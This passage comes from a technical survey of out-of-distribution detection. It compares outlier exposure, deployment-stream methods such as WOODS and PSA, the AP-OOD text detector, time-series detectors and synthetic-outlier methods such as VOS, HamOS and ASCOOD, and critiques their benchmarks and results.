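| LSUN, shrunken | 79.5% | 0.4% | 59.3% |
| LSUN, cropped | 35.3% | 0.9% | 15.0% |
| Textures | 79.4% | 17.9% | 61.4% |
| Places365 | 80.6% | 37.9% | 64.2% |
| Average | 72.1% | 11.5% | 54.3% |

The results in the third column are excellent, but they depend on the stream containing the outliers that matter. With other outliers in the stream, WOODS keeps less than a third of its average gain. The content of the stream affects the results far more than the training method does. Ordinary OE averaged 73.6% when the stream held web images and 18.9% when it held the right outliers, only 7.4 points behind WOODS. TaylorOE later did better than WOODS when both were trained on the web images. With 90% known images, Fukuda and Aizawa measured an average of 50.9% for TaylorOE and 59.9% for WOODS on their six test sets.

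WOODS also has a guarantee, proved for two classes, that the detector's loss on the stream's outliers exceeds the best achievable loss by at most a sampling error divided by the outlier fraction π. Sampling error typically shrinks with the square root of the number of images, so if outliers become ten times rarer, keeping the same guarantee takes about a hundred times as much data. The experiments used at least 5% outliers, and many real systems probably see far fewer.

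WOODS still needs some sorting in practice, since Katz-Samuels and colleagues used some labelled outliers for validation. It also assumes that known classes look the same in the deployment stream as in the labelled data. Suppose people use a bird classifier at dusk, but its labelled pictures all show birds in daylight. The detector can then learn to reject every dusk picture, even those of familiar birds, without exceeding its false-alarm limit, because WOODS measures false alarms only on the labelled pictures.

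### Sorting the stream to avoid learning differences in style

Unlabelled pictures of known classes can help with this problem if the training procedure can find them. *Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) introduced UDG, a method that uses clustering to look for them, and benchmarks in which the unlabelled training set includes known classes. In these benchmarks, a CIFAR-10 classifier might train with unlabelled images from Tiny ImageNet, which include dogs. If training labels those dogs as dogs, the network can't separate the outliers by style alone. The tests also count a dog as in-distribution whichever dataset it comes from.

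Identifying the known-class images in the unlabelled data is the hard part. *Uncertainty-Aware Optimal Transport for Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023), which introduces the ET-OOD method, reports that UDG's clustering correctly labelled under 1% of the unlabelled known images in each pass.

Peng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Sample Assignment for Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection*, sort the unlabelled images by energy. Predictive Sample Assignment (PSA) first trains on labelled images for 30 passes, then scores those images by familiarity, where lower energy means more familiar, and takes two thresholds from the scores. For CIFAR-10, an unlabelled image counts as known if it scores above the 90th percentile of labelled images, and as an outlier if it scores below the 30th. PSA ignores images in between until the next pass. Known images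 join the classification training under their predicted label, and outliers get the usual OE penalty.

Another loss term pulls together the features of images in the same class and treats all the outliers as one extra class. After training, PSA retrains the network on the final selection.

The lower threshold seems high. When PSA sets it, 30% of the labelled images fall below it, so PSA may treat many unlabelled dogs as outliers, at least at first. But the results improved when PSA set doubtful images aside. The table gives the average FPR95 over six test sets, with MSP as the score.

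| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| OE, all unlabelled images as outliers | 50.5% | 80.1% |
| UDG | 36.2% | 75.5% |
| ET-OOD | 22.8% | 76.9% |
| PSA | 13.1% | 60.4% |

An ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier trained without the unlabelled images had an FPR95 of 46.0%, so OE did slightly worse than no outlier training. PSA's FPR95 rose from 13.1% to 20.5% when all the images were sorted into two groups, with none set aside, and from 13.1% to 19.0% when the retraining was left out.

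PSA's lead over ET-OOD depends on the detection score. With a score designed for ET-OOD, the CIFAR-10 figures are 7.6% for PSA and 8.5% for ET-OOD. PSA can also perform very badly if its thresholds are poorly chosen. One pair gave an FPR95 of 87.4%, though results were stable near the pair that Peng and colleagues used.

These averages don't show how well PSA handles an unfamiliar source of outliers. Tiny ImageNet supplies both the unlabelled training images and one of the six test sets, and Peng and colleagues don't give separate results for each set. The benchmark is still a better test of whether a detector responds to content than a benchmark that counts every Tiny ImageNet picture as an outlier.

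### When deployment data are worth waiting for

The case for deployment data is strongest where chosen outlier datasets have performed worst, such as for unseen bird species. Users of a bird app would upload pictures of species the app doesn't list every day, in roughly the proportions that matter to them.

So far this is mostly an argument about what a stream would contain, because WOODS, TaylorOE and PSA all learned from mixtures that researchers had assembled from standard datasets. This is still common practice. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026), which compares detectors for plant diseases, calls the assumption behind WOODS the most realistic of those it tests, but its own stream consists of held-out plant pictures and ImageNet-O, a set of assorted objects chosen to fool an ImageNet classifier. *Medix* (2025), a newer method, uses the same mixture model as WOODS.

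Deployment data also arrive too late to help the first users. This hardly matters for a bird app, because a wrong name does little harm and the detector can improve after a month. A self-driving car needs a working detector on its first day, so its designers must rely on collected outliers or recordings from supervised test drives.

Rare events are a more lasting problem. If a kind of outlier appears once in a million inputs, a stream of 25,000 images has a 97.5% chance of containing none. WOODS would have no examples of it to learn from, however well it handles the mixture. A designer who can name the event, such as a covered lens or a stroller in the road, can collect or stage pictures of it before launch and add them to the stream later. For events that nobody has thought of, neither source provides examples, and the detector has to generalise from the outliers it has.

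## Fields where few outliers can be collected: text, time series and plant disease

Photographs are among the easiest outliers to collect, because the web has billions of them. In *AP-OOD*, Claus Hofmann and colleagues give two examples of tasks where outliers are harder to find: translating from a less widely spoken language and detecting defects in industrial machines by sound. A factory can record plenty of sound from working machines but has few recordings of faulty ones, because defects are rare.

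Three studies from 2026, on text, plant disease and time series, give some idea of how much such shortages matter.

### A text detector that can use any number of outliers

A language model turns a text into a sequence of vectors, one for each token (a word or part of a word). A common detector averages these vectors and measures the Mahalanobis distance between this average and that of the training texts. This distance accounts for how much the features vary and how they are correlated.

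Averaging a text's token embeddings can hide the difference between familiar and unfamiliar texts. In a toy example from *AP-OOD*, every familiar text has one token near (1, 1) and one near (−1, −1), while every unfamiliar text has one near (−1, 1) and one near (1, −1). Both kinds of text average to about (0, 0).

The AP-OOD detector uses attention pooling instead, a weighted average in which the weights depend on a learned vector w:

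weight of a token z = exp(β × w·z) / sum of exp(β × w·z) over all tokens in the text

Take w = (1, 1) and β = 1. The two tokens of a familiar text have w·z = 2 and −2, so their weights are 0.98 and 0.02 and the pooled vector is about (0.96, 0.96). Both tokens of an unfamiliar text have w·z = 0, so they get equal weights and the pooled vector is still (0, 0). The detector pools all the training tokens in the same way and computes

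d² = (w·pooled text − w·pooled training data)²

The distance is about 0 for the familiar text and 3.7 for the unfamiliar one. The full detector adds up these distances over many learned vectors. With β = 0, every token gets the same weight, and the method can reproduce the ordinary Mahalanobis distance.

Without outliers, training lowers the average d² on known texts. An extra term keeps the learned vectors from shrinking to zero, which would make every distance zero. With outliers, training drops that term and minimises

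sum over known texts of d² + λ × sum over outliers of −log(1 − exp(−d²))

divided by the number of texts. If λ = 1, an outlier with d² = 0.1 adds 2.35 to the sum, while one with d² = 3 adds only 0.05, so training mostly pushes away outliers that look familiar. The penalty grows without limit as d² approaches zero, so even one outlier keeps the distances from all collapsing.

### News articles and eight outliers

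Hofmann and colleagues tested the detector on a model that summarises news. The known data were 100,000 texts from XSUM, a collection of BBC articles, and the training outliers came from C4, a large crawl of web pages. They didn't test OE, because a summarising model has no classes over which to measure uncertainty. The closest substitute was a binary classifier trained on the model's features to separate known texts from outliers. They also tested Deep SVDD, which measures distance from a learned centre, and Deep SAD, a version that can use outliers.

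The table gives the share of test outliers accepted when the detector accepts 95% of known texts.

| Detector | Training outliers | CNN/Daily Mail (news) | Newsroom (news) | Reddit posts | Samsum (chats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep SVDD | None | 74.2% | 36.1% | 0.4% | 0.7% |
| AP-OOD | None | 12.9% | 5.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Binary classifier | 10,000 | 1.8% | 2.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Deep SAD | 10,000 | 1.2% | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
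| AP-OOD | 10,000 | 0.05% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The choice of detector matters a lot without outliers but very little with 10,000 of them. On CNN/Daily Mail, AP-OOD leads Deep SVDD by 61 points when neither uses outliers, but leads Deep SAD by only about one point when both use 10,000.

Between these extremes, AP-OOD had the highest AUROC at every number of outliers, and it improved as the number grew. On Reddit posts and chats, AP-OOD, Deep SAD and the binary classifier were all nearly perfect with just eight training outliers. This is striking for the binary classifier, which can't be trained without outliers, but less so for AP-OOD, which accepted almost none of these texts even without them. Posts and chats look very different from BBC articles, so eight examples may be enough only for easy cases like these.

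The results for AP-OOD without training outliers also depend on outliers, because Hofmann and colleagues chose its settings by testing candidates on held-out C4 texts, which served as validation outliers. In one comparison that varied only β, AP-OOD accepted an average of 4.0% of outliers at the best value and 25.4% at the smallest value above zero. A designer with no outliers at all could easily end up with the worse setting.

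### When 100,000 outliers make detection worse

The translation experiment used English and French, with 100,000 training outliers from ParaCrawl, a collection of translated web pages. Training with these outliers lowered the average share of outliers that AP-OOD accepted from 75.3% to 49.4%, but the effect varied greatly between kinds of text.

| Test outliers | AP-OOD, no training outliers | AP-OOD, 100,000 training outliers |
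|---|---|---|
| Koran | 91.1% | 11.6% |
| Film and television subtitles | 66.4% | 29.3% |
| Computing texts | 21.9% | 16.9% |
| Legal texts | 89.2% | 95.9% |
| Medical texts | 61.6% | 79.8% |

The three other detectors trained on ParaCrawl also accepted about 80% of the medical texts and 96% of the legal ones. The detectors work differently but use the same outliers, so the outlier set probably explains more of the failure than the design of any one detector.

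Hofmann and colleagues don't directly test either of their two motivating examples. English and French are among the languages with the most text available. A translator working from a rare language would probably also lack known texts, but the experiments always had plenty of them. Some settings of the detector overfit when the researchers trained it on 10,000 known texts instead of 100,000.

In the audio experiment, the researchers trained a classifier to recognise seven machines and used recordings of eight other machines, rather than of faults, as outliers. AP-OOD accepted 22.4% of these, compared with 36.4% for MSP. A worn pump probably sounds more like a healthy pump than like a different machine, so detecting faults in the factory is likely to be harder. The detector was trained without outliers, so the experiment also can't show how much a few recordings of faults would help.

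### Diseased apple leaves and 1,600 unrelated pictures

Devesh Shah's *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* studied a classifier that sorts apple leaves into five classes: scab, rust, powdery mildew, frog-eye leaf spot and healthy. It was trained on 8,527 images. The auxiliary set was 1,600 pictures from ImageNet-O, a collection of assorted objects, with another 400 for validation. The test outliers were cars, textures and flowers, each from a separate dataset.

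Shah compared several detectors already described with three others. The first estimates a separate probability for each of the five diseases, so all five can be low at once. The second, energy fine-tuning, trains the network to give known images an energy below one limit and outliers an energy above a second limit. The third adds a sixth class for outliers. The table gives each detector's AUROC.

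| Detector | Training outliers | Cars | Textures | Flowers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | None | 48.2% | 77.5% | 41.5% |
| Energy score | None | 51.6% | 77.7% | 40.4% |
| Separate yes-or-no outputs | None | 75.1% | 84.4% | 79.4% |
| WOODS | 1,600, mixed with unlabelled leaves | 77.7% | 87.4% | 76.2% |
| OE | 1,600 | 87.3% | 93.3% | 82.6% |
| Energy fine-tuning | 1,600 | 93.8% | 94.2% | 95.2% |
| Sixth class for outliers | 1,600 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.9% |

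For flowers, OE's 1,600 outliers gained little over what was possible without any. The separate outputs came within about three points of OE's AUROC and had a lower error rate at the 95% threshold, 74.5% against 84.7%. Measuring distance to the nearest training images in the ordinary classifier's features gave an AUROC of 81%. (Shah's text gives 58% for MSP on flowers, while the table gives 41.5%. The two add up to about 100%, so one of them may use the score with its sign reversed.)

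Shah treats the sixth class as an upper bound because it requires labelled outliers from the start. But OE also needs images labelled as outliers, and both methods used the same 1,600 pictures. The six-class network learned the diseases and the outliers together, while OE fine-tuned a finished classifier at a low learning rate. Shah tried training with OE from the start, but it didn't converge reliably on so few leaf images. Because the training differed, the experiment can't show which training target is better in general. It does suggest trying an extra outlier class first on similar problems, even though Hendrycks and colleagues found in 2018 that a "none" class did worse than OE.

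The training and test outliers came from different datasets, so the near-perfect scores don't depend on a shared source. But the task was easier than it sounds, because the detector only had to recognise apple leaves. Every known image shows one, and every outlier, in training or testing, comes from a collection of something else. The network was also pretrained on ImageNet, so it probably already had features that could distinguish leaves from cars and flowers. A network without pretraining might need many more than 1,600 outliers.

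In an orchard, the harder inputs are leaves from other crops and apple diseases that aren't on the list. Shah mentions other crops as a likely input but doesn't test them. Shah also removed some less common classes from the original dataset to simplify the problem, though these could have served as unseen diseases.

Smaller datasets also made WOODS harder to train. With Shah's first settings, its penalty kept getting stronger until validation accuracy fell by 20%. Shah had to cap the penalty's strength, update its multipliers more slowly and allow more false alarms.

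### Training on one kind of time series and testing on another

A time series is a sequence of measurements, such as a heartbeat or the motion of a wrist. In *Learning Hyperspherical Time-Frequency Representations for Time-Series Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Willian Lunardi, Samridha Shrestha and Martin Andreoni used 158 public datasets from the UCR archive, whose series have one measurement at each moment, and the UEA archive, whose series have several. They treated each dataset in turn as the known data and the others in its archive as outliers. An outlier dataset is near-OOD if it contains the same kind of signal as the known data, and far-OOD if it contains another kind.

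The training outliers always come from the group not used for testing. For a classifier of heart rhythms, a detector tested on other heart recordings trains on outliers such as audio and hand movements, and vice versa. This rule is stricter than using separate datasets, because the kind of signal also changes between training and testing.

The HyperTF detector uses one network for the signal and another for its frequencies. It combines their features and measures how far a series lies from the training data with Mahalanobis++, a rescaled Mahalanobis distance. To learn from outliers, it takes two random crops of the same outlier and pulls their features together, while pushing them away from those of other outliers and known series. The table shows the share of outliers accepted.

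| Detector | UCR, near | UCR, far | UEA, near | UEA, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OE | 72.6% | 69.2% | 76.1% | 69.3% |
| Binary classifier's features, with Mahalanobis++ | 13.3% | 3.1% | 13.3% | 7.4% |
| HyperTF, no outliers | 12.9% | 2.1% | 6.1% | 3.3% |
| HyperTF with outliers | 12.6% | 1.9% | 4.9% | 4.2% |
| HyperTF with outliers and MixOE | 12.5% | 1.9% | 4.9% | 3.0% |

OE did badly, and on near outliers it was worse than plain MSP, which accepted 67.0% of them on UCR and 62.5% on UEA. The detection score probably caused much of the problem. When Lunardi and colleagues applied MSP to HyperTF on UEA, it accepted 84.6% of near outliers, even though HyperTF's features separated them well. They didn't test an OE network with a distance score, so how much the OE network's features had learned from the outliers is unclear.

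HyperTF gained little from outliers of the other kind. The largest improvement was 1.1 points, on near outliers in UEA. Training on the smaller near group made detection of far outliers in UEA worse, raising the share accepted from 3.3% to 4.2%. Detection improved slightly for the five main kinds of signal, but the error for the remaining kinds rose from 1.3% to 5.6%. Adding MixOE, which blends outliers with known data, lowered the overall share accepted to 3.0%. MixOE made almost no difference in the other three columns, and the researchers didn't test it without HyperTF.

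The outliers also lowered the classifier's F1 score, a measure of classification quality, from 82.5% to 79.1% on UCR and from 81.7% to 80.7% on UEA. The loss on UCR is large compared with the benefit, since the share of near outliers accepted fell by only 0.35 percentage points.

The benchmark includes both Worms and WormsTwoClass, which have the same number of series of the same length and seem to be the same recordings with different labels. If one is used as the known data, a good detector should accept the other, but the benchmark counts this as an error. Such pairs may partly explain why even the best detectors accept over 12% of near outliers on UCR.

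Other pairs may be too easy, because Lunardi and colleagues stretch or shrink every outlier to the length of the known series. When the known data are worm movements, this stretches pen strokes of 8 points to 17,984, with straight lines between the original points. A detector could recognise the outliers by those straight lines.

### What a few dozen outliers can do

These studies suggest that outliers close to the known classes are scarce, but that the usual claim of scarcity is too broad. A designer can nearly always find some outliers, such as web pages, unrelated pictures or recordings from other sensors. However, the time-series results suggest that distant outliers are a poor substitute for close ones when the detector is already good.

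None of the three studies shows how detection of close outliers improves as a designer collects the first few dozen. AP-OOD comes closest, but its clearest result with eight outliers is on easy texts. Shah always used 1,600 outliers. The time-series study includes some tiny groups, such as UEA's only two heart datasets, with 15 and 12 training series, but it averages their results with those of much larger groups.

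Research on anomaly detection, which often aims to spot faults in a single system, gives more direct evidence. *Rethinking the Unsupervised Paradigm* trained detectors on different numbers of past failures from two monitored systems.

*Rethinking the Unsupervised Paradigm in Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2025) reports that detectors trained on these failures began to outperform those trained without any after about five to seven events, but not with three or fewer. Each event spans many measurements, so seven events contain far more data than seven pictures.

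Other studies found that more outliers were needed. In *Evaluating Anomaly Detectors for Simulated Highly Imbalanced Industrial Classification Problems* (2026), the best kind of detector depended largely on the number of fault examples, and detectors that used no faults still did best when 15 were available. In *Consistency-guided semi-supervised outlier detection in heterogeneous data using fuzzy rough sets* (2025), several detectors given 30 labelled outliers beat the best unsupervised one on 13 of 20 datasets. Adding outliers sometimes made detection worse, perhaps because the added ones behaved differently from the others. *Label-Informed Outlier Detection Based on Granule Density* (2025) reports a similar advantage with 30 outliers, and its own method needed only five to beat the best unsupervised detector.

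A factory with 30 recordings of worn bearings could therefore reasonably hope to detect other worn bearings. These results are much weaker evidence about whether it would detect a loose belt, because the training anomalies came from the same system or dataset as the test.

The factory also has to keep some recordings for testing. If it has 40, trains the detector on 20 and the detector catches all of the other 20, the true miss rate could still be as high as 14%, at the 95% confidence level. If the recordings cover several faults, the factory would learn more by leaving one fault at a time out of training and testing the detector on that fault.

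## Generating outliers from the training data instead of collecting them

A designer with no suitable outliers can try to generate them from the training data. This would solve the scarcity problem, since anyone with a classifier has training data. It might also answer the coverage objection, because a program can place outliers where nobody has collected any. Earlier attempts with GANs gave mixed results, and methods such as MixOE and DAL still start from collected outliers. Several newer methods need neither a GAN nor collected outliers for training.

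### Sampling from the edge of each class

Much of this work builds on virtual outlier synthesis (VOS), which Xuefeng Du and colleagues introduced in 2022. VOS generates artificial feature vectors instead of images. It assumes that the features of each class are Gaussian, with a separate mean for each class and a shared covariance. It samples points from each Gaussian, keeps only those with very low density, and trains the network to give them higher energy than known images.

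Suppose a class has two features, each with a standard deviation of 1, and VOS keeps the least likely 1% of the points it draws. These points lie more than √(2 ln 100), or about 3.03, from the class mean. They form a thin ring around the class, where a detector has to draw its boundary.

If the Gaussian fitted a class perfectly, every virtual outlier would be a rare but genuine member of that class. VOS also checks a point's density only for the class it came from. If the mean for dogs is 4 standard deviations from the mean for cats, a cat outlier in that direction can be less than one standard deviation from the mean for dogs. Li and Zhang (2025), in *Outlier Synthesis via Hamiltonian Monte Carlo for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, plotted the features and observed that VOS can place outliers inside the clusters of known images.

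### Moving outliers through feature space

Li and Zhang's method, HamOS, starts between two classes and moves away from both. It rescales feature vectors to length one, so that every image becomes a point on a sphere, in 128 dimensions for the CIFAR datasets. For a pair of classes u and v, it scores a point z by

OOD-ness(z) = (distance to the k-th nearest image of u + distance to the k-th nearest image of v) / 2

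This is the target function, and the sampler should visit each point in proportion to its score. A point 0.6 from the cats and 0.8 from the dogs scores 0.7. A point 1.2 from the cats and 1.6 from the dogs scores 1.4, so the sampler should visit it twice as often.

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo does this by treating z as a ball rolling over a landscape that is lower where the score is higher. The ball has a momentum q and a total energy

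H = −log OOD-ness(z) + |q|² / 2

At each training step, HamOS makes a batch of outliers as follows:

1. For each class, find the four nearest classes and start one chain at the midpoint of each pair.
2. Give the point a random momentum along the surface of the sphere.
3. Simulate its motion in three short steps, using the slope of the landscape to adjust the momentum.
4. Accept the new position with probability min(1, exp(H before − H after)). Exact motion would keep H constant, so only small simulation errors cause rejections here.
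5. Also reject the position if it looks too much like a known class. Otherwise, continue from there.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 for five rounds and keep the positions as outliers.

For the check in step 5, HamOS estimates the density of each class around the point and divides it by the sum over all classes. The largest of these shares must be less than about 1.105 times the largest share at the starting midpoint. If that was 25%, the limit is 27.6%. This rule measures how clearly a point belongs to one class, not how close it is to known images. Where cats and dogs overlap, neither class has a large share, so an "outlier" can pass the check even if it lies among real cats and dogs.

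The target may also steer the points less than the description suggests. A random momentum in 128 dimensions has a typical length of about 11. At that length, three steps of the listed size, 0.1, would carry a point about 194 degrees, more than halfway round the sphere, while the slope of the landscape would change the momentum by only a few per cent. Unless the code scales the momentum down, the direction each point moves in is mostly random. Li and Zhang say the sampler doesn't need to converge to its target, because they mainly want variety.

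HamOS then trains on the outliers together with the known images. Its outlier loss is meant to make an outlier unlikely to belong to any known class, but the formula as printed favours confident predictions. It minimises the average of log p over the classes, which is OE's penalty with the sign reversed. For two classes, the loss is −0.69 when the probabilities are equal and −2.31 when they are 0.99 and 0.01. The reversed sign may be a misprint.

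CIDER trains the network to form compact, well-separated classes and uses no outliers. NPOS, a successor to VOS, generates outliers by adding Gaussian noise to the most isolated known features. The finished detector measures an image's distance to the nearest training images. The table gives the average share of outliers accepted when the detector accepts 95% of known images.

| Detector | Synthetic outliers | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-1K |
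|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIDER | No | 16.3% | 49.6% | 46.3% |
| VOS | Yes | 42.4% | 58.6% | 46.0% |
| NPOS | Yes | 14.4% | 51.4% | 50.4% |
| HamOS | Yes | 10.5% | 46.7% | 44.6% |

HamOS had the best average in each column. CIDER is the most useful comparison, because HamOS uses CIDER's loss for the known images and adds synthetic outliers and ordinary classification training. Its lead over CIDER shrank from 5.8 points on CIFAR-10 to 3.0 on CIFAR-100 and 1.7 on ImageNet-1K. OE's gains also shrank on larger problems. VOS did worse on CIFAR-10 than plain MSP, which accepted 32.2%, and VOS's results varied widely between runs.

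Li and Zhang also tested outliers closer to the known classes. HamOS performed best with CIFAR-10 as the known data, but no method was clearly best with CIFAR-100. They compared HamOS only with detectors that use no collected outliers, so their results don't show whether it can replace OE.

### Disturbing the object and keeping the background

ASCOOD, introduced in *Going Beyond Conventional OOD Detection* (Regmi, 2024), makes its outliers from pictures instead of features. It is partly meant to deal with misleading backgrounds. If most waterbirds in the training data appear over water, a network may treat the water as evidence of a waterbird. It will then make a confident prediction for a picture of water that contains neither kind of bird it was trained on. ASCOOD damages the bird in a training picture, leaves the water unchanged, and trains the network to make low-confidence predictions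 on the result.

It finds the bird by asking which pixels affect the prediction. The gradient G holds the derivative of the correct class's logit with respect to each colour value, and the outlier is

x′ = x + α × G

In a simplified network, the "waterbird" logit might be 4a + 0.2b, where a is a pixel on the beak and b is a pixel in the water. The gradient is then (4, 0.2), so with α = 0.1, the beak pixel changes by 0.4 and the water pixel by 0.02. ASCOOD can also set the smallest gradients to zero, which leaves more of the background unchanged.

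The change raises the logit by 1.6, so the network becomes more confident even as the bird becomes less recognisable. This makes the picture a hard outlier. Subtracting the gradient would damage the bird just as much but lower the logit, so the network would have less to learn from the result. A third option is to shuffle the pixels with large gradients.

As in OE, ASCOOD trains the network to assign equal probabilities to all classes for the altered pictures. It also standardises each feature vector by subtracting its mean, dividing by its standard deviation and multiplying by a constant σ. Every vector with m features then has length σ√(m − 1), so the network can't become more confident just by producing longer vectors.

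*Image-based Outlier Synthesis With Training Data* (Regmi, Conference on Computer Vision and Pattern Recognition, 2026) compares ASCOOD with more than 30 detectors, including two trained on collected outliers. The table again gives the share of outliers accepted. The outliers in the aircraft and car tests are aircraft and car models left out of training. The outliers for Waterbirds and for CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, share misleading features with the known data. The CIFAR tests use images of digits, house numbers, textures and scenes as outliers.

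| Known data | MSP | VOS | OE | MixOE | ASCOOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 63.8% | 57.3% | 56.8% | 70.6% | 47.9% |
| Cars | 58.2% | 63.2% | 60.3% | 42.0% | 40.8% |
| Waterbirds | 60.4% | 57.7% | 33.3% | 42.1% | 11.4% |
| CelebA | 56.0% | 54.7% | 100.0% | 77.5% | 42.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 57.5% | 53.3% | 46.8% | 68.8% | 29.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 29.9% | 38.1% | 19.5% | 52.1% | 7.7% |

ASCOOD beat both outlier-trained detectors in every row of the table, with little effect on classification accuracy. This is the best evidence so far that synthetic outliers can work better than collected ones.

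The collected outliers were not always well chosen, however. For Waterbirds, OE and MixOE trained on pictures of cars. A designer worried about watery backgrounds could easily photograph lakes, which would probably be much more useful. For the car test, MixOE trained on SUN's scenery and came within 1.3 points of ASCOOD. MixOE had missed fewer unseen cars in Zhang and colleagues' own test, where it used far more varied pictures, but their network was also already better. OE's 100% on CelebA looks like the result of failed training or tied scores, since its AUROC was 70%.

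Part of ASCOOD's advantage comes from standardising its features. Without that step, it accepted 54.9% of unseen cars, only 3.3 points fewer than MSP. Regmi's comparison doesn't include a standardised network trained without outliers, so it can't show how much the outliers add beyond standardisation.

On ImageNet-100, a hundred-class subset of ImageNet, ASCOOD accepted 23.1% of outliers on average, compared with 36.0% for Dream-OOD, which creates outlier pictures with a large image generator. Over 90% of this improvement comes from the texture images. An image with a scrambled object may look like a texture, so this may be another case of training and test outliers resembling each other. Dream-OOD did better on the plant and animal photographs from iNaturalist, accepting 14.5% compared with 18.1% for ASCOOD. On the near-OOD images of SSB-hard, the AUROC was 83.9% for ASCOOD and 83.3% for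 Dream-OOD.

### Generated outliers that belong to a known class

A program can generate a picture as an outlier without detecting that it still shows a known class. Regmi acknowledges that ASCOOD may fail to produce true outliers early in training, before the network has learned which pixels matter. VOS and HamOS can produce the same kind of error in feature space.

Fukuda and Aizawa's experiments suggest that a few images of known classes in an outlier set do little harm if they are spread evenly over those classes. Synthetic outliers that mistakenly show known classes are probably less evenly spread. They tend to fall near the edges of the classes, so they would mostly make the network unsure about unusual dogs or damaged pictures of birds, which a detector should still accept.

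In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Learning with Unreliable Out-of-Distribution Sources* (2023), Haotian Zheng and colleagues found that a generator trained on known images often produces "outliers" that still show known classes. Their remedy, ATOL, gives the network an extra task that doesn't depend on what the generated pictures show, rather than trying to remove each mistake.

A generator turns lists of random numbers into pictures. ATOL chooses two separate regions of these random inputs and labels the pictures from one region "known" and those from the other "outliers". It also constrains the generator to preserve distances, so the two groups of pictures stay apart. The network learns to separate the groups, while another loss term aligns the features of real known images with those of the generated "known" pictures. The network's ability to separate the two groups should therefore carry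 over to real inputs.

If a generated outlier looks like a dog, real dogs still have a separate group to match, so the mistake does less harm than it would in ordinary OE. This protects the known classes from bad outliers, but it doesn't ensure that the generated outliers resemble anything a deployed system will receive.

### Real outliers in the choice of settings

A method that trains without real outliers may still need them for tuning. Lee and colleagues' 2017 GAN and OpenGAN-0 both did. HamOS and ASCOOD also have many settings, and the training images alone can't show which values detect real outliers best.

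Li and Zhang varied seven settings in HamOS, including the step size, the number of rounds and the limit for rejecting points. They report that the method is robust to some of these but benefits from tuning others. They used almost the same synthesis settings for all three known datasets, changing only k and the number of stored images, which makes it less likely that they fitted the method closely to one benchmark. But all three benchmarks include textures and Places365 scenes among the test outliers, so the shared settings could still suit those tests better than others.

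ASCOOD's results depend heavily on how it makes the outliers. On cars, the model accepted 40.8% of outliers when ASCOOD added the gradient, 60.2% when it subtracted the gradient, and 63.8% when it shuffled pixels. The last two results are worse than MSP's. Yet Regmi seems to have used shuffling for CIFAR-100, where it produced the 29.9% in the table. A user with a new dataset would have to know which version to choose, and the wrong one could be worse than no outlier training. Regmi follows the OpenOOD procedures closely, and OpenOOD v1.5 supplies real validation outliers that could settle such a choice, but a factory with no recordings of faults has no real outliers to use this way.

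These scores therefore don't show how well either method would work for someone who has no outliers for tuning. A researcher could find out by holding back some known classes, using them to choose the settings, and then testing on outliers from other sources. Tuning this way requires no collecting, though it may favour settings that work best on near-OOD inputs. In 2018, Hendrycks and colleagues instead tuned OE on noise and corrupted copies of known images. With ASCOOD, corrupted copies might favour whichever recipe produces the most similar corruption.

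### Inputs that the features can't separate

Synthetic outliers reflect what the network has already learned. Like OpenGAN, VOS and HamOS can't separate a stroller from a motorcycle if the network gives them the same features. A synthetic outlier with those features would teach the detector to reject both, and one with different features wouldn't help it detect the stroller.

Training can change a network's features, but synthetic feature vectors provide little information about how to change them. They aren't computed from images, so they can't indicate which visual detail separates a stroller from a motorcycle. On ImageNet-1K, Li and Zhang also kept the first three of the network's four main stages fixed, which limits the features it can learn.

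ASCOOD sends altered pictures through the whole network, so the network can learn new features from them. But it uses the current network's gradient to choose what to alter. In the waterbird example, a pixel that the network ignores has a gradient of zero and stays unchanged. Suppose a network tells two bird species apart by their beaks and ignores their legs. ASCOOD will mainly alter the beaks, so it will rarely produce a bird with a familiar beak and unfamiliar legs. If an unlisted species differs only in its legs, the detector may go on accepting it. A photograph of that species would supply the missing example of unfamiliar legs.

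The test results fit this account but don't prove it. The synthetic methods made their largest gains on textures, misleading backgrounds and the CIFAR tests, and their smallest on ImageNet classes close to the known ones. ASCOOD improved detection of unseen cars but still accepted two in five of them.

Synthesis is therefore a reasonable choice when a designer has no relevant outliers, and it may be useful even when some are available. It doesn't remove the coverage objection, because the outliers come from the same training data and the same network whose blind spots they are supposed to correct. A better test would be to train OE with a few dozen pictures of unlisted bird species, train ASCOOD without any, and evaluate both on species that neither had used. Training a third detector on both kinds of outlier would show whether the synthetic ones still help when a few relevant photographs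 are available.
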